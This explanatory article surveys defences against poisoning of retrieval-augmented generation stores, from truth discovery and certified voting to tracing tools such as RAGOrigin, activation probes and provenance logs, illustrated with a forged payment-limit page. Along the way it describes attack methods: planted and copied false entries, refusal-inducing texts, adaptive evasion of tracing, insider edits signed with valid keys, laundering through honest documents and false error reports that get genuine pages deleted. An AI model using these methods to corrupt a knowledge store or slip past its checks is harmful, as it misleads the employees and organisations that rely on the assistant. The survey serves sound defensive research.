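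Copies cause a worse problem. If a fourth folder repeats both of the portal's claims, the confidence after two rounds is 0.99 for €50,000 and only 0.17 for €5,000. The original TruthFinder includes a damping factor, omitted here, so that sources that copy from each other don't make a claim look too certain, but damping doesn't identify the copies.

### Detecting copied sources

In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a way to use sources' claims to detect whether one source copied another. Two accurate sources will agree on many facts even if neither copied the other. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

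Suppose each source is wrong about 20% of its facts, each fact has ten equally likely wrong values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. Two independent sources give the same wrong value for 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.4% of facts. If one copies from the other, this rises to about 16%, which is 40 times as high. They give the same correct value for 64% of facts if they are independent and 77% if one copies, which is only 1.2 times as high. One shared error is about as strong a sign of copying as 20 shared correct facts. Once the software detects likely copying, it gives the copied claims less weight.

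Checking sources for shared errors can still detect copying when an attacker words every copy differently, because it compares values. However, it requires an estimate of which values are wrong. If the false claims already have more support than the true ones, the software will treat the shared errors as correct and find little evidence of copying. An attacker can also give each copy its own source and a single claim, which leaves no pattern of shared errors.

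Honest entries can also be copies. If several departments took the €5,000 limit from the same finance page, a method that correctly discounts their copies is left with one genuine source against one forged source.

Extraction software can also introduce errors. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a method developed at Google for rating websites by the correctness of the facts that software extracted from them. The method is meant to distinguish false statements on a website from extraction mistakes. An auditor needs to do the same, or a badly scanned table could make a good folder look unreliable.

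Choosing among these methods is also hard without ground truth. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve of them, including majority voting and TruthFinder, and found that testing them on only a few known facts gives a biased picture of their accuracy. A dozen policies confirmed by a finance director are therefore not enough evidence to choose the best method for the whole store.

### Truth discovery in RAG systems

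Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied truth discovery to RAG. Their system, RA-RAG, divides the store by source, such as a news website or a social media account. It turns statements in the documents into questions, and a language model answers each question separately from each source. The system then takes a vote and calculates each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winning answer, ignoring cases of "I don't know". In later rounds, a source with reliability w has a vote weighted by

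v = N × w − 1

where N is the number of sources.

One test question asked when a television series would return. Two of the six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple vote picks 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, so their combined weight was 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG chose 2017.

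In a harsher test with nine sources, the good sources were right 90% of the time and the hostile ones only 10%. Simple voting deteriorated sharply when more than four sources were hostile, while RA-RAG deteriorated much less. RA-RAG can't be this robust against every attack, because it gives all sources equal weight in the first round. If most of them consistently gave the same false answers, they would look reliable from the start.

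Hwang and colleagues also estimated how often two politicians and one social media account made true claims, using Google News as evidence. Their estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checkers. The method worked because other sources had covered most of the claims. The researchers warn that specialised topics have fewer sources to compare, and that a reliable source may suddenly spread false information if someone hacks its account. Both warnings apply to the payment limit, which few documents mention and which an insider could change in the trusted finance folder.

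Later RAG research has continued in this direction. *MultiRAG* (2025), a framework for combining several sources, cites both TruthFinder and the 2009 work on copying. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) spreads trust between related documents and uses a small NLI model. Its experiments used artificial contradictions, which may be easier to handle than the naturally occurring ones that CLAIRE found.

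Asking a language model which documents look trustworthy seems to add little. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents equally. In a preliminary experiment, a model judged how trustworthy each document was before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Such a model would have even fewer cues for spotting a forged policy written in the organization's usual style.

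### When false entries dominate the results

Voting can also protect individual answers, in some cases provably. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has a language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can therefore affect only the answer generated from it.

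The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker can insert m of them, pushing out the m lowest-ranked legitimate ones. Each inserted passage adds at most one vote to a wrong answer. If the right answer leads by more than m votes among the remaining legitimate passages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the inserted passages contain.

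With one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions on recent news. For short answers to Natural Questions, it counts keywords or combines the model's word predictions instead of counting votes, and it could guarantee a correct answer to 26–36% of questions. Its ordinary accuracy on those questions was 53–62%, so many of its correct answers had no guarantee. The tests covered only 100 questions per dataset and used small models that are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

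When half of the retrieved passages were malicious, RobustRAG could guarantee nothing. The guarantee can fail well before that, because passages that don't answer the question add no useful votes. Suppose only three of the ten retrieved passages give the payment limit and the rest discuss other payment rules. Three forged entries could then force a tie. If only one legitimate entry gives the limit, a single forged entry can do the same. Such a shortage of relevant passages is less likely on the web, where Xiang and colleagues found their passages with Google Search.

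RobustRAG protects answers but leaves the poisoned entries in the store. An operator could use it in an audit by recording which entries produced an answer that differed from the others and reviewing those entries first.

The share of false entries needed to outweigh the true ones also depends on what a system counts. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that scores each retrieved entry partly on consistency, meaning the share of its words that also occur in the other retrieved entries. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues expected poisoned entries to score higher than legitimate ones once they made up more than half of the results. The measured thresholds were 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO, three public question sets with their own stores. One poisoned entry among five retrieved is a share of 0.2, just below the threshold on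 Natural Questions.

The poisoned entries for a question all support the same false claim, so they tend to share more words than legitimate passages by different authors. But in MS MARCO, the legitimate entries also resemble each other because they are short web passages with a lot of repeated standard text. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the tipping points from the average overlap within each group. Their formula gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508, so they rejected it. An operator would have to measure the tipping point for their own store.

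At the tipping point, poisoned entries start to score better on consistency, but the models' answers don't suddenly change. To test this, the researchers varied how many of five entries were poisoned and had three models, from Anthropic, Mistral AI and Meta, answer the same 100 questions. The poisoned entries had already evaded the defence's first filter, which is possible if the attacker knows how it works.

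| Poisoned entries among five | Attack success rate | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Agreement was almost as high with no poisoned entries, so the table doesn't quite support Mohanty and colleagues' conclusion that agreement falls as correctness rises. High agreement doesn't show whether the answers are right. The models came from different companies but were given the same five entries, so the same false evidence led all of them to wrong answers.

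Acting on disagreement was also risky. When the models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted entries and tried again. With no poison present, this removed a legitimate entry for 11 of the 100 questions because the models had phrased the same fact differently. An auditor who wants a useful second opinion should therefore consult different evidence, such as the signed policy, and not just add another model.

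### Conflicts that counting can't settle

A contradiction check can't find a false entry that no other entry contradicts, such as a forged policy that has replaced the only genuine page. TruthFinder would give the forged policy's limit a higher score than it gave the true one. An uncontested claim from a source with a reliability of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.91, while the true €5,000 limit got only 0.76 in the first round of the example because another source contradicted it.

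The auditor can also look for indirect contradictions. For example, if the limit were really €50,000, the store shouldn't contain a training example in which a manager has to approve a €12,000 invoice. A language model can list such consequences of a claim and search for entries that conflict with them. But only 2.7% of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were indirect, so these conflicts may be rare or hard to find. An operator should at least count how many claims appear in only one document, because finding no conflict is almost no evidence that those claims are true.

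A forged update is meant to contradict the rest of the store. CorruptRAG relies on this by presenting the true answer as outdated. An auditor who always trusts the newest entry will accept the forgery, while one who trusts the majority will reject it but will also reject every genuine update until enough other documents agree with it.

Adding dates to the claims can remove many false alarms, but it can also hide a forgery. A payment limit of €5,000 until February doesn't contradict a limit of €50,000 from March, so software that takes dates into account would remove the pair from its list of conflicts even if the higher limit is forged. It is safer to keep a separate list of changed values and check whether someone with the authority to make each change approved it. For the payment limit, the auditor could ask for a record of the decision to raise it.

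A majority vote can also reject a true entry if there are enough copies of a false one. If the genuine policy page is the only entry with the €5,000 limit, two forged entries that agree on another figure are enough to outvote it. The forged figure may spread without the attacker's help, as when a clerk repeats it in a handover note. The auditor should therefore count independent origins instead of entries, and treat the note and the entry it relied on as one. The count may still be tied, with one origin for each figure.

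A RAG system has to answer the clerk within seconds, so it needs an automatic rule for choosing between the two figures. An auditor has more time, so they can set both entries aside and ask the finance director, who has to settle the question only once, however many copies there are.

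## Tracing a wrong answer back to its entries

When the finance department noticed the unapproved payment, the engineer had to find the entries behind the wrong answer to the clerk's question. Researchers use the term attribution for tracing an answer that someone has reported as wrong to the entries that produced it. This requires much less searching than auditing the whole store, because an entry can affect an answer only if it is retrieved for the question. The engineer could start with the handful of entries most similar to the clerk's question and ignore millions of others.

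### Judging each entry against the reported answer

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Xin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present as the first such system for RAG, works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the k entries most similar to the question.
2. A language model reads each entry alongside the question and the reported answer, and judges whether the entry steers a reader towards that answer. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether the answer is correct.
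3. The system removes the entries judged responsible and retrieves again, so that lower-ranked entries move up. It stops when it has found k harmless ones.

The loop matters because an attacker may have planted more entries for the question than the system retrieves at once.

In tests with three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned entries and flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate ones. The miss rate rose to at most 4.7% when the planted text was written to deceive the judging model, either by stating that it supported the correct answer or by including that answer.

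### How RAGOrigin finds its suspects

Largely the same team later developed RAGOrigin, the tracing system presented in *Who Taught the Lie?*. It relies on measurements instead of a model's assessment of each entry.

RAGOrigin first ranks the entries by their similarity to the question and cuts the ranking into groups of k. It gives each group in turn to the language model, as if those entries were the search results, and a second model checks whether the new answer matches the reported one. The search stops when half of the groups tested no longer reproduce the reported answer. With k = 5, it might go like this:

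| Group | Entries by rank | Reproduces the wrong answer? | Groups that reproduce it so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 6–10 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 11–15 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 16–20 | No | 2 of 4, so the search stops |

This leaves 20 candidates. RAGOrigin gives each of them three scores:

- **Similarity** is the retriever's own score for the question and the entry.
- **Relevance** measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the entry.
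- **Influence** measures how likely the small model finds the reported answer after reading the entry and the question.

The last two are average logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and values closer to zero mean higher probabilities. RAGOrigin uses a separate small model to calculate these averages because many commercial models don't output the necessary probabilities.

The three scores have different scales, so the software standardises each one by subtracting its mean across all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. It then averages the three results.

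Suppose the attacker planted seven entries with the €50,000 limit, five in the first group and two in the second, and that the genuine policy page is also in the second group. The scores below are invented, and the standardised values are in brackets.

| Candidates | Similarity | Relevance | Influence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 planted entries | 0.90 (1.27) | −1.0 (1.29) | −0.5 (1.36) | 1.31 |
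| Genuine policy page | 0.88 (0.86) | −1.4 (0.73) | −3.5 (−1.11) | 0.16 |
| 12 other entries | 0.80 (−0.81) | −2.5 (−0.81) | −3.0 (−0.70) | −0.77 |

Finally, RAGOrigin splits the candidates into two clusters so that each final score is closer to its own cluster's average than to the other's. Here the planted entries form one cluster, averaging 1.31, and the other 13 entries form the second, averaging −0.70. RAGOrigin labels the cluster with the higher average as poisoned. The genuine page scores well above the other legitimate entries because it is also similar and relevant to the question. Only its low influence score keeps it out of the poisoned cluster.

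Splitting the candidates into two clusters always puts some in the higher one, even if none are poisoned. It also works badly if all of them are poisoned. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a variant that examined only the top five entries, and it missed 48% of the entries planted by one version of PoisonedRAG. The published figures imply that all the entries it examined were poisoned, so the split wrongly cleared about half of them. RAGOrigin ensures that there are legitimate entries for comparison by continuing until half of the groups give other answers.

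### What the tests found

The RAGOrigin tests covered seven datasets and fifteen attacks. Five of the datasets were public question sets with their own stores, one was a combined store of 16.7 million entries, and one consisted of open-ended questions. The main results cover nine attacks on the five question sets, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of legitimate entries and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones.

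These rates apply only to the short list of candidates. In one test on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter flagged no candidates and was about 57% accurate, so about 57% of the candidates were legitimate and 43% were poisoned. With five planted entries per question, that suggests about 12 candidates, seven of them legitimate. At a false-positive rate of 3%, about one legitimate entry would be flagged for every five reports, which a person could easily check.

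RAGForensics did almost as well against attacks that planted a specific false answer. But under an attack called Phantom, whose planted texts make the model refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned entries on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. The attack still succeeded on 90% and 74% of the questions, respectively, after the researchers deleted the entries RAGForensics had found, but on none after they deleted the entries RAGOrigin had found.

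The judging model seems to be the weak point. In an example from a similar attack, a planted text told the answering model to refuse, but the judging model described the text as merely repeating the question and labelled it harmless. RAGOrigin doesn't need a model to detect the attack, because it measures how likely the refusal becomes when the model is given the text.

RAGOrigin also passed a test that resembles the hardest case for a contradiction check, in which a forged page has replaced the only genuine one. The researchers assumed the attacker could delete entries, so they removed every text that gave the correct answer to a targeted question. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted entries and flagged no legitimate ones. It should also be able to find the misleading entry that mentions only the director's signature. Every sentence in that entry is true, but the influence score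 depends on the answer an entry leads to. The study didn't test such a case.

Tracing an answer took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the judging model, so neither time nor cost is a reason to trace only the most serious reports.

### Attackers who know the method

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested three ways an attacker could adapt planted entries to evade RAGOrigin. The attacker could add a legitimate passage on the same subject to make the entry look more ordinary, combine two planted texts aimed at different questions so that the entry seems less responsible for either answer, or add a string of characters chosen to lower the relevance and influence scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed almost none of these entries and flagged at most 4% of legitimate ones.

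The attackers didn't try to lower the similarity score, because that would also make the system less likely to retrieve their entries. An attacker who lowers the other two scores still needs the entries to make the model produce the false answer, so the entries are likely to keep some influence on that answer.

In a further test, pairs of planted texts misled the model only when it read both. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of these texts, even though the influence score could be expected to fail when neither text produces the false answer alone. One likely reason is that each text repeated the targeted question, which would raise its similarity and relevance. A pair written like ordinary policy pages could be harder to find.

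Both tracing systems assume the attacker wants one particular answer. An attacker who only wants to make the assistant unreliable could plant entries that lead to different wrong answers each time. A report of one such answer gives the software much less to match, and neither study offers a solution.

### Errors that nobody planted

Some wrong answers come from the model itself. To check for this after tracing, RAGForensics deletes the entries it flagged and reruns the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, it classifies the error as not caused by an attack. For RAGOrigin, Zhang, Xin and colleagues propose asking the model the question without any retrieved entries. If the model still gives the reported answer, they attribute the error to the model. They collected 100 wrong answers from each question set with no poison in the store, and this check correctly recognised 97% of them.

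Neither check separates honest errors in the store from planted ones. If an employee typed €50,000 by mistake, the model wouldn't give that figure without the entry, so the software would trace the answer to the employee's page and label the page poisoned.

The checks can also wrongly clear a poisoned store. If the planted falsehood is a common misconception, the model may repeat it even without the planted entry. This can happen with a public tax rule, but not with a private payment limit.

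A model can also produce a wrong answer from a correct entry. Suppose the genuine policy page gives both the €5,000 limit and the €50,000 threshold for a director's signature, and the model's answer mixes up the two figures. Tracing will then lead to the page because it strongly influenced the answer. The fix is to rewrite the page more clearly, so somebody needs to read a flagged entry before deleting it.

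Knowing which words in the entry mattered would help that reader. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which searches for them by rerunning the exact prompt that led to the wrong answer with parts hidden, first whole entries, then sentences, then phrases. It then repeatedly halves the most influential phrase, keeping a shorter piece whose removal still prevents the wrong answer. In the planted policy page, this might leave just the amount. An operator could then remove a planted sentence from a legitimate entry and keep the true facts around it.

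RAGCharacter needs a log of the original prompt and examines only the entries in that prompt, so it would miss planted entries that ranked just below the top k. RAGOrigin is designed to include those entries.

### The report supplies the truth

All of these methods assume that somebody already knows the answer is wrong. They need no list of correct facts because the person who reports the answer has done the fact-checking. That person doesn't have to know the right answer. If a finance director reports only that "no approval needed" can't be right for a €20,000 invoice, that is enough to trace every planted entry behind the answer. Checking one answer also takes an expert much less work than reading the entries one by one.

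Cui and Liu's system depends on a report of a wrong answer, although they write that it needs no verified correct answer to start from. They define the trigger for a search as an answer that matches an incorrect statement in a retrieved entry, so somebody has to know that the statement is incorrect. The software in their published procedure checks only whether the answer overlaps with the text of a retrieved entry, which would also be true of most correct answers.

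Suppose the store is clean, but a clerk wrongly remembers the limit as €50,000. The assistant says that a €20,000 invoice needs approval, and the clerk reports this as an error. The genuine policy page best explains the answer, so RAGForensics and RAGOrigin would probably both flag that page. If the operator deletes flagged entries automatically, the store loses the correct limit because of the clerk's mistake.

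An attacker could also deliberately report correct answers as wrong to have legitimate documents removed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person verify the reports. Without this step, anyone who can submit feedback can get entries deleted, even if they have no write access to the store. An insider could plant the €50,000 entry and then report every answer that gives the genuine limit. Once the genuine page was removed, the store would no longer contain a contradiction that could expose the forgery.

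The operator can prevent this with fairly little effort by having the finance director confirm that an answer is wrong before tracing it. Users don't need to repeat the answer exactly, since RAGOrigin's error rates hardly changed when the reported answers were paraphrased.

Wrong answers that nobody reports are harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker has planted five entries for each of 100 questions. Employees have asked ten of these questions and noticed that three of the answers were wrong. Even perfect tracing would find only 15 of the 500 planted entries, missing 97% of them. The other 485 include entries that have already misled someone and dormant ones that no question has retrieved. The miss rate of less than 1% in the tests applies only to entries behind reported answers.

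### Removing one entry and watching the answer

Some methods look for signs of poisoning while the system answers a question, without waiting for a complaint. One is ZKIP, part of a defence called RAGuard by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*. (Other researchers have used the same name for unrelated work, including a defence based on wider retrieval and perplexity.)

ZKIP first has the model answer the question from all k retrieved entries. It then repeats the question k times, leaving out a different entry each time, and calculates a score for each entry:

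A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

Here s is the similarity between the embeddings of the answers generated with and without the entry, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the entry is left out. The reasoning is that a poisoned entry changes the answer and raises the model's uncertainty by contradicting the other entries. ZKIP discards the entry with the highest score before the model gives its final answer.

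Suppose leaving out the planted entry changes the answer from "no approval needed" to "approval needed" and reduces the uncertainty by 0.2. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.7, the planted entry scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. An entry about travel rules that doesn't affect the answer scores 0.

On a version of Natural Questions in which 10% of the samples were poisoned, ZKIP reduced the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because between 33 and 190 questions in each condition were open to attack and at most one retrieved entry per question was poisoned. Kumar and colleagues haven't yet tested ZKIP against PoisonedRAG. The retriever also found the correct passage for only about 26% of the questions, so the test is weak evidence of how often ZKIP would discard a correct entry that the model needed.

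Kumar and colleagues describe several ways in which ZKIP can fail, and most of them apply to the payment limit. If two planted entries both give €50,000, leaving out either one doesn't change the answer, so both get a low score. If the clerk asks for the limit itself, the answers "€50,000" and "€5,000" may have such similar embeddings that ZKIP barely detects the difference. And if the genuine policy page is the only entry that gives the limit, leaving it out changes the answer the most, so ZKIP would discard the one entry the clerk needs. This last problem should be less common in a store like Wikipedia.

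### Looking for words that several entries push

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for planted entries that work together. For each retrieved entry, TRACE calculates which words most strongly affect how likely the model is to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:", ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same influential word or phrase occurs in several entries, TRACE treats it as a possible planted answer.

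TRACE then repeats the calculation for each candidate phrase, this time measuring which words make the model more likely to produce that phrase. If influential words again recur across several entries, it raises an alarm. If an attacker had planted five payment pages, TRACE might show that "€50,000" was the answer the attacker wanted, before anyone complained. In tests against PoisonedRAG, it identified part of the planted answer for about 90% of the questions on two question sets and for more than 70% on HotpotQA.

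The operator can choose how many entries must share a phrase. In the balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm for about 13% of clean questions. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 8%. In a comparison at a more sensitive setting, TRACE detected at least 95% of attacks. RAGForensics, with the same small models as judges, detected 85–99% even though it was given the planted answer.

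But legitimate entries also agree with each other. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with three models on 17 clean sets of search results, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests, and in most of those cases the phrase it reported was the correct answer. It could also flag a company rule that is well documented in the store. TRACE would usually miss a single planted entry, because even its most sensitive setting requires a phrase to be influential in three entries.

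### Reading the model's internal activity

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of poisoning in the answering model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. It records the activations for the last word of the prompt and uses a small neural network to compare them with labelled examples. If the closest example is one in which planted texts misled the model, RevPRAG flags the answer as poisoned.

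RevPRAG detected 97–99.9% of poisoned answers in the main tests. Its false-positive rate was mostly between 1% and 2%, but reached 7% for one combination of model and question set. Unlike TRACE, it also worked when only one of the five retrieved entries was poisoned, detecting at least 97% of poisoned answers and flagging at most 4.9% of correct ones.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models usually don't give their customers. It also needs labelled examples, which the operator would have to make by planting poison in a copy of the store. Tan and colleagues compared poisoned answers with correct answers to public questions, using models that are now old, so it is unclear what pattern the network learned. If it detects that the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, it may not work for a private payment limit.

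RevPRAG also flags an answer without showing which entries caused it. An operator could pass the flagged answer to RAGOrigin, using the flag in place of a user's report. But a flag is weaker evidence than a report from someone who knows the facts, so a person should confirm that the answer is wrong before the operator deletes anything.

### Probe questions

ZKIP, TRACE and RevPRAG all need a question. An auditor can supply questions by having a language model write some for every entry in the store. These are called probe questions, and an audit could use them as follows:

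1. A language model reads each entry and writes one or more questions that it answers.
2. The RAG system answers each question, and the software records which entries it retrieved.
3. One or more of the three methods check how the answer came about.
4. A person compares the suspicious answers with a reference truth, such as the signed policy.
5. RAGOrigin traces the answers that are confirmed as wrong back to their entries.

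None of the studies tested such an audit, but we can estimate its cost from the figures used earlier. ZKIP needs six answers per question when k is 5. Assume that each prompt contains 150 tokens of instructions and question in addition to the entries, and that each answer is 30 tokens long. Including the writing of the question, each entry then takes about 4,400 input and 200 output tokens. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, one question per entry would cost about $1,450 for the Wikipedia store of 2.68 million entries, and about a dollar for the supplier portal's folder of 2,000. With Claude Sonnet 5, it would cost about $29,000 and $22. (ZKIP also needs the probabilities of the words in each answer, so the operator has to choose a provider that supplies them.)

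Checking false alarms would take more work. If TRACE wrongly flagged the answers to 13% of the questions, there would be about 350,000 answers to check for the Wikipedia store and about 260 for the folder. At RevPRAG's false alarm rate of roughly 1% to 7%, the folder would have between 20 and 140. A finance expert who spent two minutes on each could check that many in less than five hours, compared with about 67 hours for reading all 2,000 entries.

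The operator would need an open model for TRACE and RevPRAG, because both depend on the model's internal calculations. If the company's assistant uses a commercial model, the audit could run on an open one. But the same entry may affect the two models differently, so an answer that looks normal in the audit could still be wrong in daily use.

### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Writing a question from each entry works well for a plain falsehood. The planted page that gives the limit as €50,000 will probably lead to a question about the payment limit, and the system will probably retrieve the page for that question. This would test a dormant entry before any employee asked about it.

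This method works less well for the misleading entry that mentions only the director's signature. A language model given that entry would probably generate a question about when a payment needs a director's signature, and the answer, above €50,000, is correct. The harm occurs only when a clerk asks whether a €20,000 invoice needs approval. The auditor might still catch the entry with a question written from the genuine policy page, unless an attacker has removed that page.

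Questions written from other entries retrieve a planted entry less reliably. Xu and colleagues measured a 12–38% chance of retrieval for other questions on the same topic. If each probe question had an independent chance in that range, ten questions would all miss the planted entry between about 1% and 28% of the time. The actual miss rate could be higher, since questions written by one language model tend to resemble each other.

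Some planted entries affect the answer only if the question contains a particular trigger word or phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may ask a hundred questions on the right subject and get only normal answers. Conversations cause a similar problem. An employee may ask about a supplier, then about an invoice, and then write "Can I pay it?" A separate probe question can't reproduce that history, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues designed RAGOrigin only for single questions.

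Real questions from the query log help the auditor word probe questions, because they include the abbreviations and half-finished sentences that employees use. They don't cover subjects that nobody has asked about yet. The auditor can also list the entries that no probe question has retrieved and write more questions for those. But a retrieved entry has been tested only with the questions that retrieved it, and the attacker may have written it for a different one.

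## Records of origin, rollback and removal

Probe questions test only the entries they retrieve, and a contradiction check needs a second entry about the same fact. Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, who added it and when, can cover the whole store. If an auditor can't tell whether the payment limit is €5,000 or €50,000, they can use provenance to investigate who could have written the page and whether an attacker had that person's access.

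This question is often easier to answer, because a company has a limited number of accounts, folders and import tools that can write to the store. But knowing who had access doesn't establish whether a page is true, since a page may contain an honest mistake even if no attacker could use the account it came from, and a page from a compromised account may be genuine.

### Signatures and change logs

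To sign a document digitally, software calculates a short fingerprint of the text, and the signer's private key turns that fingerprint into a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone later changes €5,000 to €50,000, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer was right or that the key's owner was the person using it.

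A change log records what happened to an entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records in AI agents, lists the useful fields. These include the source, time, writer and supporting evidence for a new entry, and the previous version and reason for the change for an update. In the payment example, the previous version would show that the limit was €5,000 before it rose to €50,000 on 12 March. The reason field might name a decision that the finance director could confirm or deny.

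An attacker who can write to the store may also be able to rewrite the log. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory system that signs each entry with its writer's key and keeps a log that accepts only additions. The log's fingerprint depends on every earlier record, so anyone who has kept an old fingerprint can detect a rewritten history. The system also records which entries a model used to write a new one. A summary of an outside email therefore stays linked to the email, and the system can refuse a sensitive action that relies on the summary.

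An assistant's citations can't replace these records. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the attack on vendor bank details mentioned earlier, in which Microsoft's Copilot gave the attacker's account number and cited a legitimate-looking file.

### An insider with a valid key

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes a defence for government systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Its second version focuses on altered figures and has three layers:

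1. The provenance layer blocks documents without a valid signature.
2. The claim layer extracts amounts and percentages, works out what each refers to, and compares them with the figures in other sources.
3. The time layer flags changes that fall outside the usual schedule, such as a tax threshold that changes in June when the authority normally announces changes in autumn.

An insider with a valid key can change a number and sign the new version, and the first layer will accept it. Patil points out that this attack succeeds exactly as often as it would with no defence. The design therefore needs the other two layers.

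Patil tested the claim layer on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, using 430 attacks that changed a genuine figure. RAGShield detected all 430, while an embedding-based filter missed 81.6%. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998 even when a tax deduction was raised from $15,000 to $65,000.

The perfect score covers only figures that appeared in at least two passages, which was true of 86 of the 199 distinct kinds of figure in the publications. The test for false alarms is also weak because it used 100 Wikipedia passages without any government figures, so RAGShield had nothing to compare and couldn't have raised a false alarm. In a smaller test with three simulated sources, RAGShield detected 83.3% of attacks when all the sources were correct and 45.8% when all three were poisoned. It also missed amounts in formats its extraction rules didn't recognise, such as numbers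 written out in words.

An insider who edits the only page with the payment limit would get past both the signature check and the comparison with other sources. The time layer might catch the edit if the company normally revises its limits in January and the insider makes the change in March, but an insider who knew the schedule could wait until January. The change log would still show the old figure, but someone would have to read the log and ask who approved the new one.

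### Trust scores for sources

Some systems give each entry a trust score and rank less trusted entries lower in the search results. This score usually depends only on the channel through which an entry arrived, whereas TruthFinder estimates reliability from conflicting claims. *Utility Under Attack* tested such a system in an assistant's memory. The system gave high scores to what users typed and low scores to web pages and the output of other tools. Writers could lower their own trust level but not raise it.

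At the default setting, the score had no measurable effect. It could offset a difference in similarity of at most 0.175, but the attacker's entries gained 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions. A stronger setting raised the accuracy of the answers from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless. In another test, where the evidence needed to answer the questions had also arrived through untrusted channels, the system retrieved none of it for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

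A company could easily run into the second situation. If suppliers send their contracts through the portal, a strong penalty on portal entries would hide genuine contracts from the clerk. The study suggests limiting how many of the top-k places untrusted entries can take, but its author hasn't built such a system. Using the scores in an audit is less risky because they are only needed to set the order in which someone reads the entries.

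### Narrowing the audit to one account

Suppose the company's store holds 100,000 entries, and the log shows that the €50,000 page came from a purchasing department account on 12 March. The employee remembers typing the account's password into a fake login page on 9 March, and the IT department reset it on 27 March. At two minutes per entry, reviewing the whole store would take about 3,300 hours. Reviewing only the entries that the account added between 9 and 27 March would take far less time.

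| Entries to examine | Number | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole store | 100,000 | 3,333 hours |
| Everything the account ever added or changed | 1,400 | 47 hours |
| What it added or changed from 9 to 27 March | 60 | 2 hours |

The two-hour audit is safe only if the log is complete. A log that records uploads but not edits would miss an altered page, and administrators or import tools may write to the database without leaving any record. To test for gaps, the engineer can have software calculate each entry's fingerprint and look for a matching record in the log. Any entry without a match belongs in the audit. Records of entries that have since disappeared are also worth checking, because the attacker may have deleted a genuine page.

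The engineer also has to know when the attacker gained access. The date of the forged page shows only that this happened on or before 12 March, and the earlier date relies on the employee's memory. Login records would be better evidence. Dates written in the documents don't help, because whoever uploads a document can choose them. If the employee is the attacker, there is no fake login page to date the attack from, and the engineer should examine all 1,400 entries and anything the employee could have written through shared accounts.

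Finally, the false claim must not have been repeated in a document with a trusted origin, as it would be in the clerk's handover note. Security researchers call this laundering. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk with Copilot and adds that the attacker can delete the original once an honest employee has repeated the claim. The employee's document would not be among the 60 entries.

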